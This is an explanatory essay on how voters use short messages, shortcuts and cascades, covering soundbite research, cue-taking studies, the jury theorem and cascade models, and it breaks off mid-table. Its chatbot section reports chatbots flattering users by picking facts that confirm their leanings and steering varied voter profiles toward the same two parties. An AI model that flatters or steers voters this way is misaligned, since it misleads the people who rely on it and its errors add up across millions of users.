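Short messages are easier to repeat, and the statements that Americans heard from politicians on television news became much shorter in the two decades after 1968. In *Sound Bite Democracy*, Hallin (1992) measured how long people spoke without interruption in the networks' election coverage. The average fell from about 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988.

| | 1968 | 1988 |
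|---|---|---|
| Average soundbite, candidates and other prominent people | 48.9 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Average soundbite, ordinary voters | 13.6 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Share of election coverage filled by soundbites | 17.6% | 5.7% |

In 1968 nearly a quarter of soundbites lasted a minute or more, but in 1988 only 4 percent lasted at least 20 seconds. In a separate count of ABC, CBS and NBC coverage, Kiku Adatto got almost the same averages for presidential candidates, 42.3 seconds in 1968 and 9.8 seconds in 1988.

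Hallin emphasised two reasons why politicians' soundbites became shorter. After Vietnam and Watergate, journalists became less willing to pass on politicians' words untouched. In the 1970s, local stations found that news could make a lot of money, so they hired consultants, who often recommended a tighter and faster programme. The networks came under the same pressure after 1977. Better editing equipment also contributed, but Hallin doubted that it was the main reason, because editors in 1968 already cut voters' remarks to 13.6 seconds. They knew how to make short clips but did not think them suitable for major politicians.

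Hallin did not want a full return to the old style, because the newer reports were more analytical and some checked candidates' claims about their own records. He saw no benefit to viewers in a 1968 report that gave Richard Nixon 43 seconds to talk about his Aunt Olive. But he thought a whole paragraph from a politician often let viewers follow an argument and judge it for themselves, which a nine-second clip inside a reporter's story does not.

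CBS tried to reverse the trend by promising to air longer soundbites, according to First Things' *New research shows that the political soundbite has been shrinking* (2011). Any improvement did not last. The average soundbite for presidential candidates was 7.3 seconds in 2000, according to Miller's *Sound Bites Get Shorter*. Erik Bucy and Maria Grabe put it at about eight seconds for the elections after 1992, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They also found that the clips did not contain more policy content than before, and that footage of candidates without their words took up more airtime than the soundbites. There were still only slightly more than two soundbites per story, according to The American Prospect.

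According to First Things, political soundbites had been shrinking for more than a century by 2011. If so, television cannot have started the decline. *Critical Thinking via Storytelling* (Jabarian and Sartori, 2023) cites research suggesting that political language has also become simpler over time, and simpler still around elections. Simpler language is not always worse, since a speaker can give a good reason in plain words. Shorter clips are a clearer loss because editors have to leave something out.

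### A slogan, its argument and its rebuttal

Take an invented measure, a property tax to pay for a city's buses. It would raise $10 million a year in a city with 10,000 households. Its opponents' slogan has ten words:

- "The new bus tax costs your family a thousand dollars."

Their argument for it has 35:

- "The tax will raise ten million dollars a year, according to the city's own budget. The city has ten thousand households. Divide one by the other and you get a thousand dollars for each household."

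The slogan is wrong, and a supporter of the tax could explain why in 61 words:

- "That figure assumes that households pay the whole tax. Offices, shops and warehouses pay seven of the ten million dollars. Homes pay the other three million, which is three hundred dollars for the average household. The tax rises with property value, so a family in a small flat pays less than that and a family in a large house pays more."

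At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking pace, the three take these times:

| | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 10 | 4 |
| Argument for it | 35 | 14 |
| Rebuttal | 61 | 24 |
| All three | 106 | 42 |

The whole exchange just fits into the average soundbite of 1968. In 1988 a speaker had time for 22 words, enough to say the slogan twice but not enough for either the argument or the rebuttal. An argument is longer than its conclusion because it also includes the reasons. A rebuttal usually has to explain what is wrong with the claim and then what is right. Some rebuttals can be short because a single fact disproves the claim, but rebutting most claims about taxes and budgets requires a calculation.

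The supporter could answer with a slogan of his own, such as "The average household pays three hundred dollars". The voter can then choose between the two figures only by which party gave each one or by which sounds more familiar. Judging by familiarity favours whichever side paid for more advertisements. The statements in Stump and colleagues' experiment were about as long as a slogan, averaging 7.3 words, and people there also had little but familiarity to judge by.

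Airtime is limited even if producers mean well. A half-hour broadcast that covered nothing but San Francisco's 25 ballot measures would have 36 seconds for each side of each measure, enough for 90 words. Anyone can now watch a whole speech online, so airtime matters less than it did in 1988, but viewers' time is still limited.

The size of the audience makes this worse. If a neighbour tells you that the bus tax will cost you a thousand dollars, you can ask where the figure comes from, and he needs the other 35 words only if you do. A broadcaster has to choose one length for everybody. With a million viewers, the rebuttal takes up nearly 6,800 hours of their time, and bored viewers will change the channel, as politicians know. Hallin noted that candidates' advisers write one-liners because producers broadcast them. Television reporters then complain about one-liners in nine-second clips.

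### Whether short messages do harm

Hallin and Adatto measured what the networks broadcast, not what viewers learned from it. Bonatti (2023), in *The Epistemic Vices of Democracies in the Age of Populism*, concludes that populist leaders exploit people's imperfect reasoning with "easy arguments". He cites plenty of research on biased reasoning, but he assumes that the arguments do damage because they are easy. The illusory truth experiments measure people's judgement and show that repetition can mislead it. They rarely compare short claims with longer ones, but they bear on length indirectly because short claims are easier to repeat. A campaign can say a four-second slogan ten times in 40 seconds.

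Jabarian and Sartori tested the effect of format on 706 Americans. Everyone read the same facts about whether companies should pay people for their data, presented as tweets, a medium-length Facebook post or a newspaper article. The researchers then measured whether people had come to see good considerations on both sides. The Facebook post did this best, mostly among people who enjoy thinking hard. The experiment covers only one issue, and people can see both sides of a question without getting it right. A better test would give people the same false claim with rebuttals of different lengths and check what they believed a month later. Since about 2000, researchers have also closely studied whether people give up a false belief they already hold when they hear a correction.

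Short messages can also help voters. A voter who trusts nurses may learn most of what they want to know from the six words "The nurses' union supports this measure," if the statement is true. In the 1990s, political scientists began to test how well such cues serve voters. Short messages can contain reasons too, as those in the 2023 experiment on party leaders did.

A short promise is also easier to check than a long one. George Bush's 1988 pledge, "Read my lips: no new taxes," fit easily into a soundbite and left out how he would pay for the government. But when he agreed to raise taxes in 1990, millions of people remembered the pledge, and his opponents used it against him in the 1992 campaign.

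## The 1990s: whether voters' shortcuts work

In the early 1990s, several American political scientists argued that shortcuts, such as following a nurses' union's endorsement, work well enough for most people to vote sensibly without much study. They accepted Converse's evidence that most voters know little about politics, but considered it less important than he did. The union's endorsement helps a voter only if the nurses understand the ballot measure and want roughly what the voter wants.

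The best-known defence was Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), which described what he called low-information rationality. In the chapter *Acquiring Data*, he built on Downs's idea of free information and argued that people learn a good deal about public affairs while looking after their own. Shoppers see prices rise, home buyers watch interest rates, and about half the electorate knew the unemployment rate to within a point or two. When petrol prices jumped in 1979, 80 percent of Americans cut back, and by early 1980 President Jimmy Carter had the lowest approval rating of any president since the Second World War, a judgement voters could reach without studying energy policy.

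Popkin also thought that voters use this information sensibly. Their view of the national economy affects their votes more than changes in their own finances do. This is reasonable, because a person's income also depends on health, luck and their employer, so the national economy is better evidence of how the government is doing. People also follow the subjects that concern them. In 1987, 17 percent of Americans knew that the convicted spy Jonathan Pollard had worked for Israel, compared with 65 percent of American Jews.

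Some of Popkin's evidence also fits explanations less flattering to voters. In 1948 nearly seven in ten American adults did not know what the Taft-Hartley Act was, though it was a major law curbing trade unions. Earlier researchers took this as a sign of indifference. Popkin pointed out that 77 percent of the act's opponents voted for Harry Truman and 82 percent of its supporters voted for Thomas Dewey, so the issue seemed to matter to those who knew about it. But some Democrats may have disliked the act because Truman did, as the experiments on party cues would lead us to expect.

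Popkin's most colourful example comes from 1976, when President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought this gave Mexican American voters good reason to doubt that Ford understood their concerns. The political scientist Larry Bartels replied in *How smart is the American voter?* that the test was easy but that neither he nor Popkin knew whether it was reliable. Ford may have cared about Mexican Americans as much as his rival for the Republican nomination, Ronald Reagan, did. Popkin's examples show that voters' shortcuts take little effort and look reasonable, but not how often they lead to the right choice.

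### Five measures on car insurance

Arthur Lupia, another American political scientist, used an election to compare voters who had a shortcut with voters who did not. In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures about car insurance. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. Some of the insurers' money went through organisations that appeared to speak for consumers. Neither major party backed any of the measures, so voters could not follow their party.

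Voters did have other cues. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, which would cut insurance rates by 20 percent. In an October poll, 70 percent of voters had a favourable impression of him, including 60 percent of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*.

Lupia questioned a few hundred voters in the Los Angeles area as they left the polls. He asked them which measures would do each of four things, such as limiting lawyers' fees or giving discounts to good drivers, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure. He then compared each group's votes with those of the well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

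| Proposition | Knew little, but knew the industry's position | Knew a lot, but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Voters who knew little except where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. On Proposition 103, voters who knew neither the insurers' position nor the details of the measure were 49 points away from the best-informed group. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, concluded that a widely available shortcut let badly informed voters behave like relatively well-informed ones.

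His knowledge score was lenient, however, because it gave points for boxes that people left blank. Someone who ticked boxes at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. If the score counts only the boxes people ticked and subtracts a point for each wrong one, the gaps in the first column grow to between 3 and 8 points, while those in the last column range from 11 to 36. Knowing the industry's position still helps a good deal, but the groups no longer look identical. The people who knew it may also have followed the campaign more closely in ways that Lupia's four questions missed, in which case some of the shortcut's apparent benefit comes from other things they had learned.

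### When to trust advice

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when it makes sense to follow someone who may be lying. They call a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. As Lupia (2004) explains in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a speaker will persuade her only if she thinks he knows the answer and shares her interests. For her to choose competently, both beliefs must also be true.

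A simplified version of their model shows how the two conditions interact. Let *k* be the probability that the adviser knows which option is better for the voter, and *c* the probability that he has the same interests as she does. If he knows and shares her interests, he tells the truth. If he knows and has opposite interests, he lies. Suppose that an adviser who does not know just guesses. Then

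chance that the advice is right = 1/2 + *k* × (*c* − 1/2)

If *k* and *c* are both 0.9, the advice is right 86 percent of the time. If the adviser knows nothing (*k* = 0) or is as likely to be an opponent as a friend (*c* = 0.5), the advice is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If *k* is 0.9 and the voter thinks *c* is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, she expects advice that is right 86 percent of the time but gets advice that is right 23 percent of the time. The insurers' consumer-friendly organisations could mislead voters in this way.

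In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a voter can't rely on doing the opposite of whatever a known enemy recommends, because an enemy who expected this would recommend the option he dislikes. Advice is therefore informative only when *c* is above one half. Spending is harder to fake than words, since no industry is likely to spend $65 million to defeat a measure it secretly wants. Voters who knew which side the insurers were paying for had learned something even if they distrusted everything the insurers said.

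Laws and institutions can make up for a lack of trust. In laboratory experiments, Lupia and McCubbins paid people a dollar each time they correctly predicted a coin toss, and gave them an adviser who sometimes knew the result and sometimes profited from their mistakes. People followed the advice and predicted well when the penalty for lying was large enough or when someone was likely enough to check the adviser's statement. A telephone experiment with 1,464 people tested the same idea on politics. Interviewers said that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The host's position influenced people most if they thought he knew about the subject and usually agreed with them.

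Lupia had already described in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), how rational voters without trustworthy cues can vote for measures that lead to the outcome they like least, and how well-funded groups can exploit this. The defence of shortcuts was therefore conditional from the beginning, and whether ordinary voters meet the conditions often enough is an empirical question.

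### Comparing real votes with informed ones

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels tried to test whether voters' shortcuts work in presidential elections. Using surveys taken after the six elections from 1972 to 1992, he compared the votes of well-informed and poorly informed people from similar social backgrounds. He used the difference to estimate how each person would have voted with full information.

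Actual votes fell about halfway between the estimated informed votes and coin tosses. If well-informed people with a certain background had a 70 percent chance of voting Democratic, for example, the typical voter with that background might have a 60 percent chance. On average, people's chances of voting Democratic differed by about ten percentage points from the estimates for well-informed people with the same background. Shortcuts therefore helped voters do better than chance, but left a large part of the gap between chance and informed voting.

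Bartels's method assumes that the well-informed members of a group want the same things as the rest. But people who follow politics closely may hold different values that surveys do not record, and some of the gap in how the two vote would then reflect real preferences instead of mistakes. This is a serious objection to the exact figure, but such differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

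Lau and Redlawsk avoided the problem by inventing the candidates, so they knew everything a voter could have learned about them. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) reports four experiments with 657 American adults, none of them current college students. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their political views and then took part in a mock presidential campaign on a computer, with a 22-minute primary and a 12-minute general election. Headings such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down the screen, six at a time. Clicking on one opened the details, but the other headings kept moving, so nobody could read everything. Occasionally a 20-second advertisement took over the screen.

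The computer recorded which items people opened. Nearly everyone used all five shortcuts Lau and Redlawsk were studying: the candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, standing in the polls, and appearance. These made up 43 percent of the items people opened.

Lau and Redlawsk then worked out which candidate each person should have chosen by their own standards, and called a vote for that candidate *correct voting*. They assumed that a kind of information mattered to a person who had looked it up for at least two candidates. They scored each candidate on it from −1 (as bad as possible by that person's views) to +1 (as good as possible), and averaged the scores. Suppose a voter looked up crime, defence and a trade union's endorsement. A candidate who scores 0.6, −0.2 and 1 averages 0.47, while one who scores 0.8, 0.2 and −1 averages zero, so a vote for the second would be a mistake.

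In the primaries, heavy use of party, ideology and endorsements raised the probability of a correct vote by 20 percent among people who knew a lot about politics, but lowered it by almost 21 percent among people who knew little. The likely reason is that a label is only as useful as the facts a person can infer from it. An expert who sees the word "Republican" can usually guess the candidate's positions on taxes, defence and abortion. Freeder and colleagues later found that many Americans don't know which party holds which position, so they can infer much less from the word.

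Experts' knowledge can also mislead them. In one experiment, some participants saw an opposing candidate who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others.

| Chance of a correct vote among experts | Relied heavily on party | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing candidate typical of the party | 81% | 55% |
| Opposing candidate with mixed positions | 58% | 77% |

The experts who relied on party filled in the positions they expected, sometimes wrongly. Lippmann's witnesses in Göttingen may likewise have filled in what they expected from their stereotype of a brawl.

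These results count strongly against the idea that shortcuts make up for ignorance, but the numbers are rough. The analysis of primaries included 254 people, and the analysis of mixed candidates included 178. Lau and Redlawsk did not assign people to use shortcuts, so novices who relied on labels may have differed from other novices in other ways. The campaign lasted about half an hour and allowed no conversation with friends. However, the study's measure counted the endorsements and party labels that people had looked up, which should have made users of shortcuts look better. Novices still did worse.

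Lau and Redlawsk had earlier estimated that about 75 percent of voters in recent real presidential elections voted correctly, meaning for the candidate who was best by their own standards. That is much better than chance, but it means about one voter in four chose the wrong candidate. Lau and Redlawsk also suggested that printing endorsements and candidates' pictures on the ballot would mainly help people who already know a lot.

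Ballot measures give voters even less to go on than candidates do, because they have no party label. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins ran a study like Lupia's in San Diego in 2008. They interviewed 1,002 of the 2,053 voters they approached leaving the polls. The study was about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to produce half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Electricity companies spent most of the nearly $30 million used to oppose it.

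Burnett and colleagues first asked whether voters wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and later in the interview asked how they had voted. About 26 percent had voted against their stated preference. Voters who knew that the electricity companies opposed the measure voted much like those who knew facts about it, as Lupia had found. But neither group matched its votes to its preferences any better than voters who knew nothing about the measure. Lupia had compared badly informed voters with well-informed ones and assumed that the latter voted correctly.

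Most mistakes were made by people who wanted more renewable energy. Of these, 36 percent voted no, while only 12.5 percent of those who did not want it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues thought that many people vote no when a measure is confusing. This shortcut takes very little effort, since it needs no information, and it keeps things as they are. Proposition 7 may also have been a badly written law that some supporters of renewable energy had good reasons to reject. In that case some of the "mistakes" were good judgement, and the study gives no way to separate these from real mistakes.

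### Whether mistakes cancel out

Even if many individual voters choose badly, the electorate might still choose well. If 80 million of 100 million voters know nothing and toss a coin, their votes split almost exactly evenly. If the other 20 million are informed and favour candidate A by 60 to 40, A wins with about 52 percent of the vote, the same winner as if only the informed had voted.

This argument holds only if the mistakes are random. If the uninformed favour B by just 52.5 to 47.5, their 4 million extra votes for B cancel the informed voters' 4 million extra votes for A. Lau and Redlawsk thought that much of the error must lean one way, because voters share the same news coverage and biases. Bartels's estimates support them. Mistakes partly cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have if everyone had been fully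 informed, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. A gain of five points changes the margin between two candidates by ten, enough to decide a close election.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough group of voters who are each right slightly more than half the time will almost surely choose correctly, as in Martinelli's more hopeful case. But the theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, and a small bloc of voters who share one mistake can lead the group to the wrong choice.

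If 10,001 voters are each right only 51 percent of the time, about 5,100 of them vote correctly on average, and chance typically moves this number up or down by about 50. A correct majority needs 5,001 votes, about 100 below the average, so the probability of a correct majority is about 0.98.

Now suppose 200 of the 10,001 voters (2 percent) follow the same newspaper endorsement, and it is wrong. The other 9,801 still vote independently, and about 4,999 of them are right on average. That is two votes short of the 5,001 needed for a majority, and the probability of a correct result falls to about 0.48.

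A shared cue can make the majority less likely to be right, even if the cue itself is usually right. Suppose the newspaper is right 80 percent of the time. Each of its 200 followers is sensible to rely on it, because their neighbours are right only 51 percent of the time. When the newspaper is right, the majority is almost certain to be right too, but when it is wrong, the majority has only a 0.48 chance of being right. The overall probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.90, which is lower than the 0.98 the electorate would have reached without the newspaper.

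As the electorate grows, the outcome depends more on the size of the bloc and less on luck. The table shows the chance of a correct majority when each voter outside the bloc has a 51 percent chance of being right.

| Share of voters following one wrong cue | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters | 100 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1.5% | 56% | 68% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 48% | almost 0% |
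| 2.5% | 43% | 29% | almost 0% |

In a small town, a bloc shifts the odds moderately. In a large country, it makes almost no difference until it reaches about 2 percent of the electorate, and beyond that it nearly always decides the result. When the other voters are right more often, it takes a larger bloc to outvote them. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the bloc must reach about 17 percent to cancel their lead.

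Different shortcuts may mislead voters in different directions, so that the errors cancel. How well they cancel depends on how many independent sources the electorate follows. Suppose that every voter follows a source that is right 80 percent of the time, and that the sources have equal numbers of followers and make unrelated mistakes.

| Independent sources | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
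| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 15 | 99.6% |

Voters as a group almost never get the answer wrong when they follow fifteen unrelated sources, but if they all follow one source, they do no better than that source.

### Asking a chatbot

By 2026 many voters could use chatbots as a shortcut to answer questions about any race or measure. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That would be roughly one adult in five, though it includes searches of every kind. Voters told NPR they used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, compare candidates for governor in tables, and check viral claims.

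One of them, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except for candidates allied with Donald Trump's movement, and that he leans left on immigration. He then compared the Senate candidates against these preferences. ChatGPT found little about the Democratic candidate's views on immigration, and it did not assume that she held her party's usual ones. A voter relying on the candidate's party label would have guessed her views, as the experts did in Lau and Redlawsk's experiment.

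A chatbot can therefore apply a voter's own priorities to each candidate, which an endorsement can't. It can also explain its answer and respond to objections. This might narrow the gap between experts and novices, because a novice can ask what "Republican" implies. But Johnson already knew which issues mattered to him and which politicians he wanted to avoid. Someone who doesn't know what to ask may get much less from the same conversation.

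The best evidence on learning comes from Britain. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Researching political issues with a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the web did. The trials measured what people knew about issues, not whether they then voted in line with their own views. Voters who would otherwise do no research might also gain more from a chatbot than those who would have searched the web.

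An adviser must know the answer, and chatbots do not always meet this condition. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the 2026 midterm elections, reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. The second condition, that the adviser shares the voter's interests, is harder for a voter to check. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose their sources, so it is hard to know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

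Batista also worried that a chatbot that flatters its users may select facts that support what the voter already leans towards, so that people end up more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". Johnson had noticed the same tendency and called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Flattering everyone would strengthen mistakes on both sides, which may roughly cancel in the count, whereas a chatbot that favoured one side would push millions of people in the same direction, and their mistakes would add up.

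A Dutch test suggests that chatbots can share such errors. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters with various political views and asked how these people should vote. In about 56 percent of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, either the far-right Party for Freedom or the alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, even for voters whose views matched another party. Because these two parties are far apart, the error would have taken votes from the parties between them without clearly moving the country left or right. Companies have since replaced their 2025 models, and the newer ones may do better.

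Chatbots' mistakes are probably correlated. Millions of people use the same few models, which companies train on much of the same text and by similar methods, and chatbots that search the web may find the same pages. A voter who misreads a ballot measure affects one vote, but if a popular chatbot misreads it, everyone who asks about that measure may get the same wrong answer. Three chatbots from three companies may therefore be less useful than the three independent sources in the table.

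Few people probably copy a chatbot's advice on every race, and many will combine it with their party's position and their friends' opinions. But the 2 percent example shows that even a small bloc can matter, at least when the other voters are barely better than chance. Voters know least about minor races and obscure ballot measures, which are also where voters told NPR they rely on chatbots. If more than half of the voters in such a race followed the same chatbot, they would decide the result, and the electorate would be right exactly as often as the chatbot.

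## 1992 onward: how a whole population settles on a wrong belief

Voters can come to share a mistake by following the same misleading newspaper or chatbot. Since the early 1990s, economists, philosophers and physicists have built mathematical models in which a whole population can settle on a false belief without any such source, even though everyone reasons sensibly from what they know. In some models the error is permanent, while in others people would eventually correct it, but perhaps not within a lifetime.

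### Following the people ahead

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. An *information cascade* begins when other people's choices are such strong evidence that it makes sense for someone to ignore their own information.

Suppose the members of a neighbourhood association take turns saying whether a new bus tax would be good or bad for the town. Before anyone speaks, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Each member has done a little research, which points to the right answer two times in three. They hear what earlier speakers concluded but not why, and if the evidence for the two answers is equal, they go with their own research.

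The first speaker reports what she found. The second also reports his own finding, because even if it contradicts hers, the evidence is equal and he goes with his own. If both say "bad", the third speaker says "bad" even if her own finding was "good", because she has two findings against one. The fourth speaker learns nothing from her, because he knows she would have said "bad" in any case. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says "bad" whatever he found, and so does everyone after him. If the first two speakers disagree, their findings cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

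If the tax is in fact good, the first two speakers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, both right with probability 4/9, and in disagreement with probability 4/9. A disagreement only restarts the process, so the chance that the cascade is a wrong one is

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The chance that a population settles on a wrong belief this way is the same whether a hundred people follow or a hundred million. If 101 people had voted without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 3,000 times, consistent with the jury theorem. An endless line of people choosing in turn does about as well as five people voting independently.

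| Each person's research is right | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 1,001 independent voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 40% | less than 0.1% |
| 67% | 33% | 20% | almost never |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | almost never |

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade in the example from 20 to about 29 percent, because a speaker who tosses a coin may not reveal what he found in his research.

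The third speaker does the best she can for herself, but her findings never reach anyone else. If speakers also reported what they had found, the evidence would keep growing and nearly everyone would end up right. Letting people express degrees of confidence can also help. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), cascades generally do not form when people can vary their choices continuously, because each choice then reveals a little of what the person knows.

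However, adding only one more answer can make things worse. Suppose that each speaker's research is right 70 percent of the time, that the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and that the penalty for "undecided" is 0.25. The first speaker expects to lose 0.3 by reporting her finding, so she says "undecided" whatever she found. The second speaker learns nothing from her and does the same, and so does everyone after, so nobody ever reveals a finding. With only "good" and "bad" to choose from, the average penalty would have fallen to about 0.16.

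A town can also do worse when its first speaker is slightly better informed than everyone else. If her research is right 70 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 67 percent of the time, the second speaker defers to her and so does everyone after him. The whole town is then right 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if she were no better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which prevents this.

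A cascade is easy to break. Even after a million people have said "bad", the case for "bad" rests on just two findings. If someone publishes one contrary report that is as reliable as one member's research, the next person whose own research says "good" will say so. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 calculations, where each person's information is right 75 percent of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81 percent with no published reports, 86 percent with an average of one, and 98 percent with an average of ten. The reports have this effect even though they are no more reliable than each person's own information.

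Permanent cascades also require that people want the same thing. *Social learning with private and common values*, by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, shows that if people's tastes differ, then under weak conditions a long enough sequence of choices always reveals the truth. Some people choose against the crowd because of their tastes, so choices remain informative. Learning the truth can still take a long time, and progress can be irregular.

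### How often cascades break

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the experiment with sequences of 20 or 40 people, longer than in most earlier studies. Each person received a private signal, saw all the earlier choices and then chose between two options. The theory predicted that nearly every sequence would settle into a cascade that lasted to the end. A cascade started in all 322 sequences, but somebody broke it in 297 of them. In the sequences of 40 people, only 8 of 116 cascades lasted.

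In 84 percent of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a signal that contradicted it. Cascades often collapsed and formed again, and when the new one favoured the other option, the switch was usually from the wrong answer to the right one. The published version of the paper, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), reports strong evidence that people gave their own signals too much weight. This is a mistake for the individual, but it gives everyone later in the line more evidence.

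An earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt, with signals that were right two times in three, shows why wrong cascades break about one and a half times as often as correct ones. People went against a cascade a little over 25 percent of the time when their own signal contradicted it, and nearly 5 percent of the time when it agreed. Two people in three have a contradictory signal in a wrong cascade, compared with one in three in a correct one, so about 18 percent of choices go against a wrong cascade and about 12 percent against a correct one.

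These results count strongly against permanent error of this kind, at least in the laboratory. But the figure of 297 breaks overstates how open-minded people were, since a single contrary choice in a line of 40 counted as a break. Each participant also had a private signal as good as anyone else's, and knew it. Many voters, by contrast, have no information of their own about a bus tax, so they have no grounds for contradicting the crowd. Groups may also punish dissent. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) included a version of the experiment that rewarded people for conforming, and observed substantial cascades.

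Outside the laboratory, researchers have found many cases of people copying earlier choices. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey, patients have turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them, and professional traders in Chicago followed other people's incorrect choices over their own private information. When researchers let people download songs in several separate online markets, different songs became popular in each, which suggests that chance early choices mattered a good deal. Ballots are secret, but American presidential primaries take place in sequence, so later voters can see who won the earlier states. John Kerry's early victories over Howard Dean in 2004 helped him win later states.

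It is harder to show that any of these crowds were in a cascade. Voters may have moved to Kerry because they wanted to back a likely winner. Copying also stops mattering once people can judge the results for themselves. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. As Schumpeter pointed out, voters can seldom try out a policy this way.

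### Too little room for the arguments

People in a cascade go wrong because they do not hear one another's reasons, but even people who hear all the reasons can go wrong if they cannot remember them all. In *Rational social and political polarization* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer and colleagues simulated groups whose members exchanged reasons but had limited memory. When members made room by dropping reasons that did not fit with the others they remembered, the groups tended to split into opposed camps.

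Dropping such reasons is defensible, because if most of what a person knows points one way, an argument for the other side is more likely to contain a mistake he hasn't spotted. A much simpler version of the model shows how this leads to lasting error. In it, people can remember three arguments, and when they hear a fourth, they drop one that goes against the side they already lean towards. Someone who remembers two arguments for the tax and one against will replace the one against as soon as he hears a third in favour. From then on he drops every opposing argument when he hears it.

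If 60 percent of the arguments in circulation favour the right side, about 65 percent of people will hear at least two right-side arguments among their first three and settle on that side. The other 35 percent will settle on the wrong side and stay there, even if they hear thousands more arguments. People who dropped arguments at random would also be on the wrong side about 35 percent of the time, but they would keep changing sides. If people kept a running tally, nearly all of them would reach the right side, because it would almost certainly be ahead after 1,000 arguments.

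*Mental ability and common sense in an artificial society* (Malarz and Kułakowski, 2018) models people who forget nothing but understand only messages close to something they already know. Messages are points on a square whose left and right halves stand for the political left and right, and the media send equal numbers from all parts of it. When people could understand messages up to 0.3 of the square's width away, their opinions were balanced after 100 messages. When the limit was 0.03, nearly everybody was firmly on the left or firmly on the right.

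Everyone would eventually understand the whole square and correct this error, but Malarz and Kułakowski point out that a person's lifetime may be too short. Their result after 100 messages is less striking than it looks, because with a limit of 0.03 a person at first understands only about one message in 350. About three in four people would still know nothing but the message they started with. These people's opinions are extreme because they have heard almost nothing they could understand. That may describe some voters, but it is closer to ignorance than to a considered wrong belief.

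### When it makes sense to stop listening

People with limited memory may also have good reason to stop listening. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) models a biased expert who supplies the evidence. The expert could be a television channel that wants the bus tax passed whether or not it is good for the town. It can't invent evidence, but it can choose when to stop reporting. The viewer can't remember every report. He has only a few possible states of mind, such as "against", "undecided" and "for", and each report may move him from one to another.

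Suppose he starts undecided, moves one step with each report, and makes up his mind permanently when he reaches "for" but stays open to persuasion when he is "against". The channel can then bring him to "for" just by continuing to report, because even if the tax is bad, there will eventually be enough favourable reports in a row. He can prevent this by also making up his mind permanently when he reaches "against".

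The viewer should have two final verdicts, after which he ignores all further evidence, and should oppose the tax if the channel goes silent before he reaches either one. Opposing the tax by default gives the channel a reason to keep reporting. Liu and Miao proved that no other kind of rule does better. If each report points the right way two times in three and the tax is equally likely to be good or bad, the best he can do is as follows.

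| States of mind | Chance that the final verdict is right |
|---|---|
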